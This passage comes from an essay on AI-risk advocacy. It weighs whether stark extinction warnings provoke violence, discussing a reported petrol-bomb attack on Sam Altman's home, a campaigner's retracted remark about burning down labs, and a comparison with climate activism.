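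Sherman's approach differs from hiding one's views as long as he actually arrives at extinction, which Leicht doubts that a popular movement would do.

### The attack on Altman's home

The most serious objection to plain warnings is that they may provoke violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, and he reportedly had a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment."

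People who blame rhetoric can point out that someone who believes AI companies are about to kill everybody may see burning down a building as the lesser evil. Careless language adds to this risk. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

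Transformer put more of the blame on political exclusion, meaning the lack of a broad movement through which angry people could act. Many strangers online celebrated the attack, apparently because they resented billionaires, and few seemed to be thinking about superintelligence.

The suspect's history fits neither explanation neatly. He had read and written about extinction, but so had thousands of people who never attacked anyone. He had also found a campaign that organised lawful protests, so he had some peaceful outlet, though he may have thought it was achieving nothing. If warnings make violence more likely, the effect on any one listener must be extremely small, but across an audience of 100 million it could still produce another attack.

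Transformer argued that warnings need not lead to violence, since decades of alarming messages about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because climate campaigners usually describe a disaster that unfolds over generations and has millions of contributors. A warning that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years gives an unstable person a much closer deadline and far fewer people to blame.
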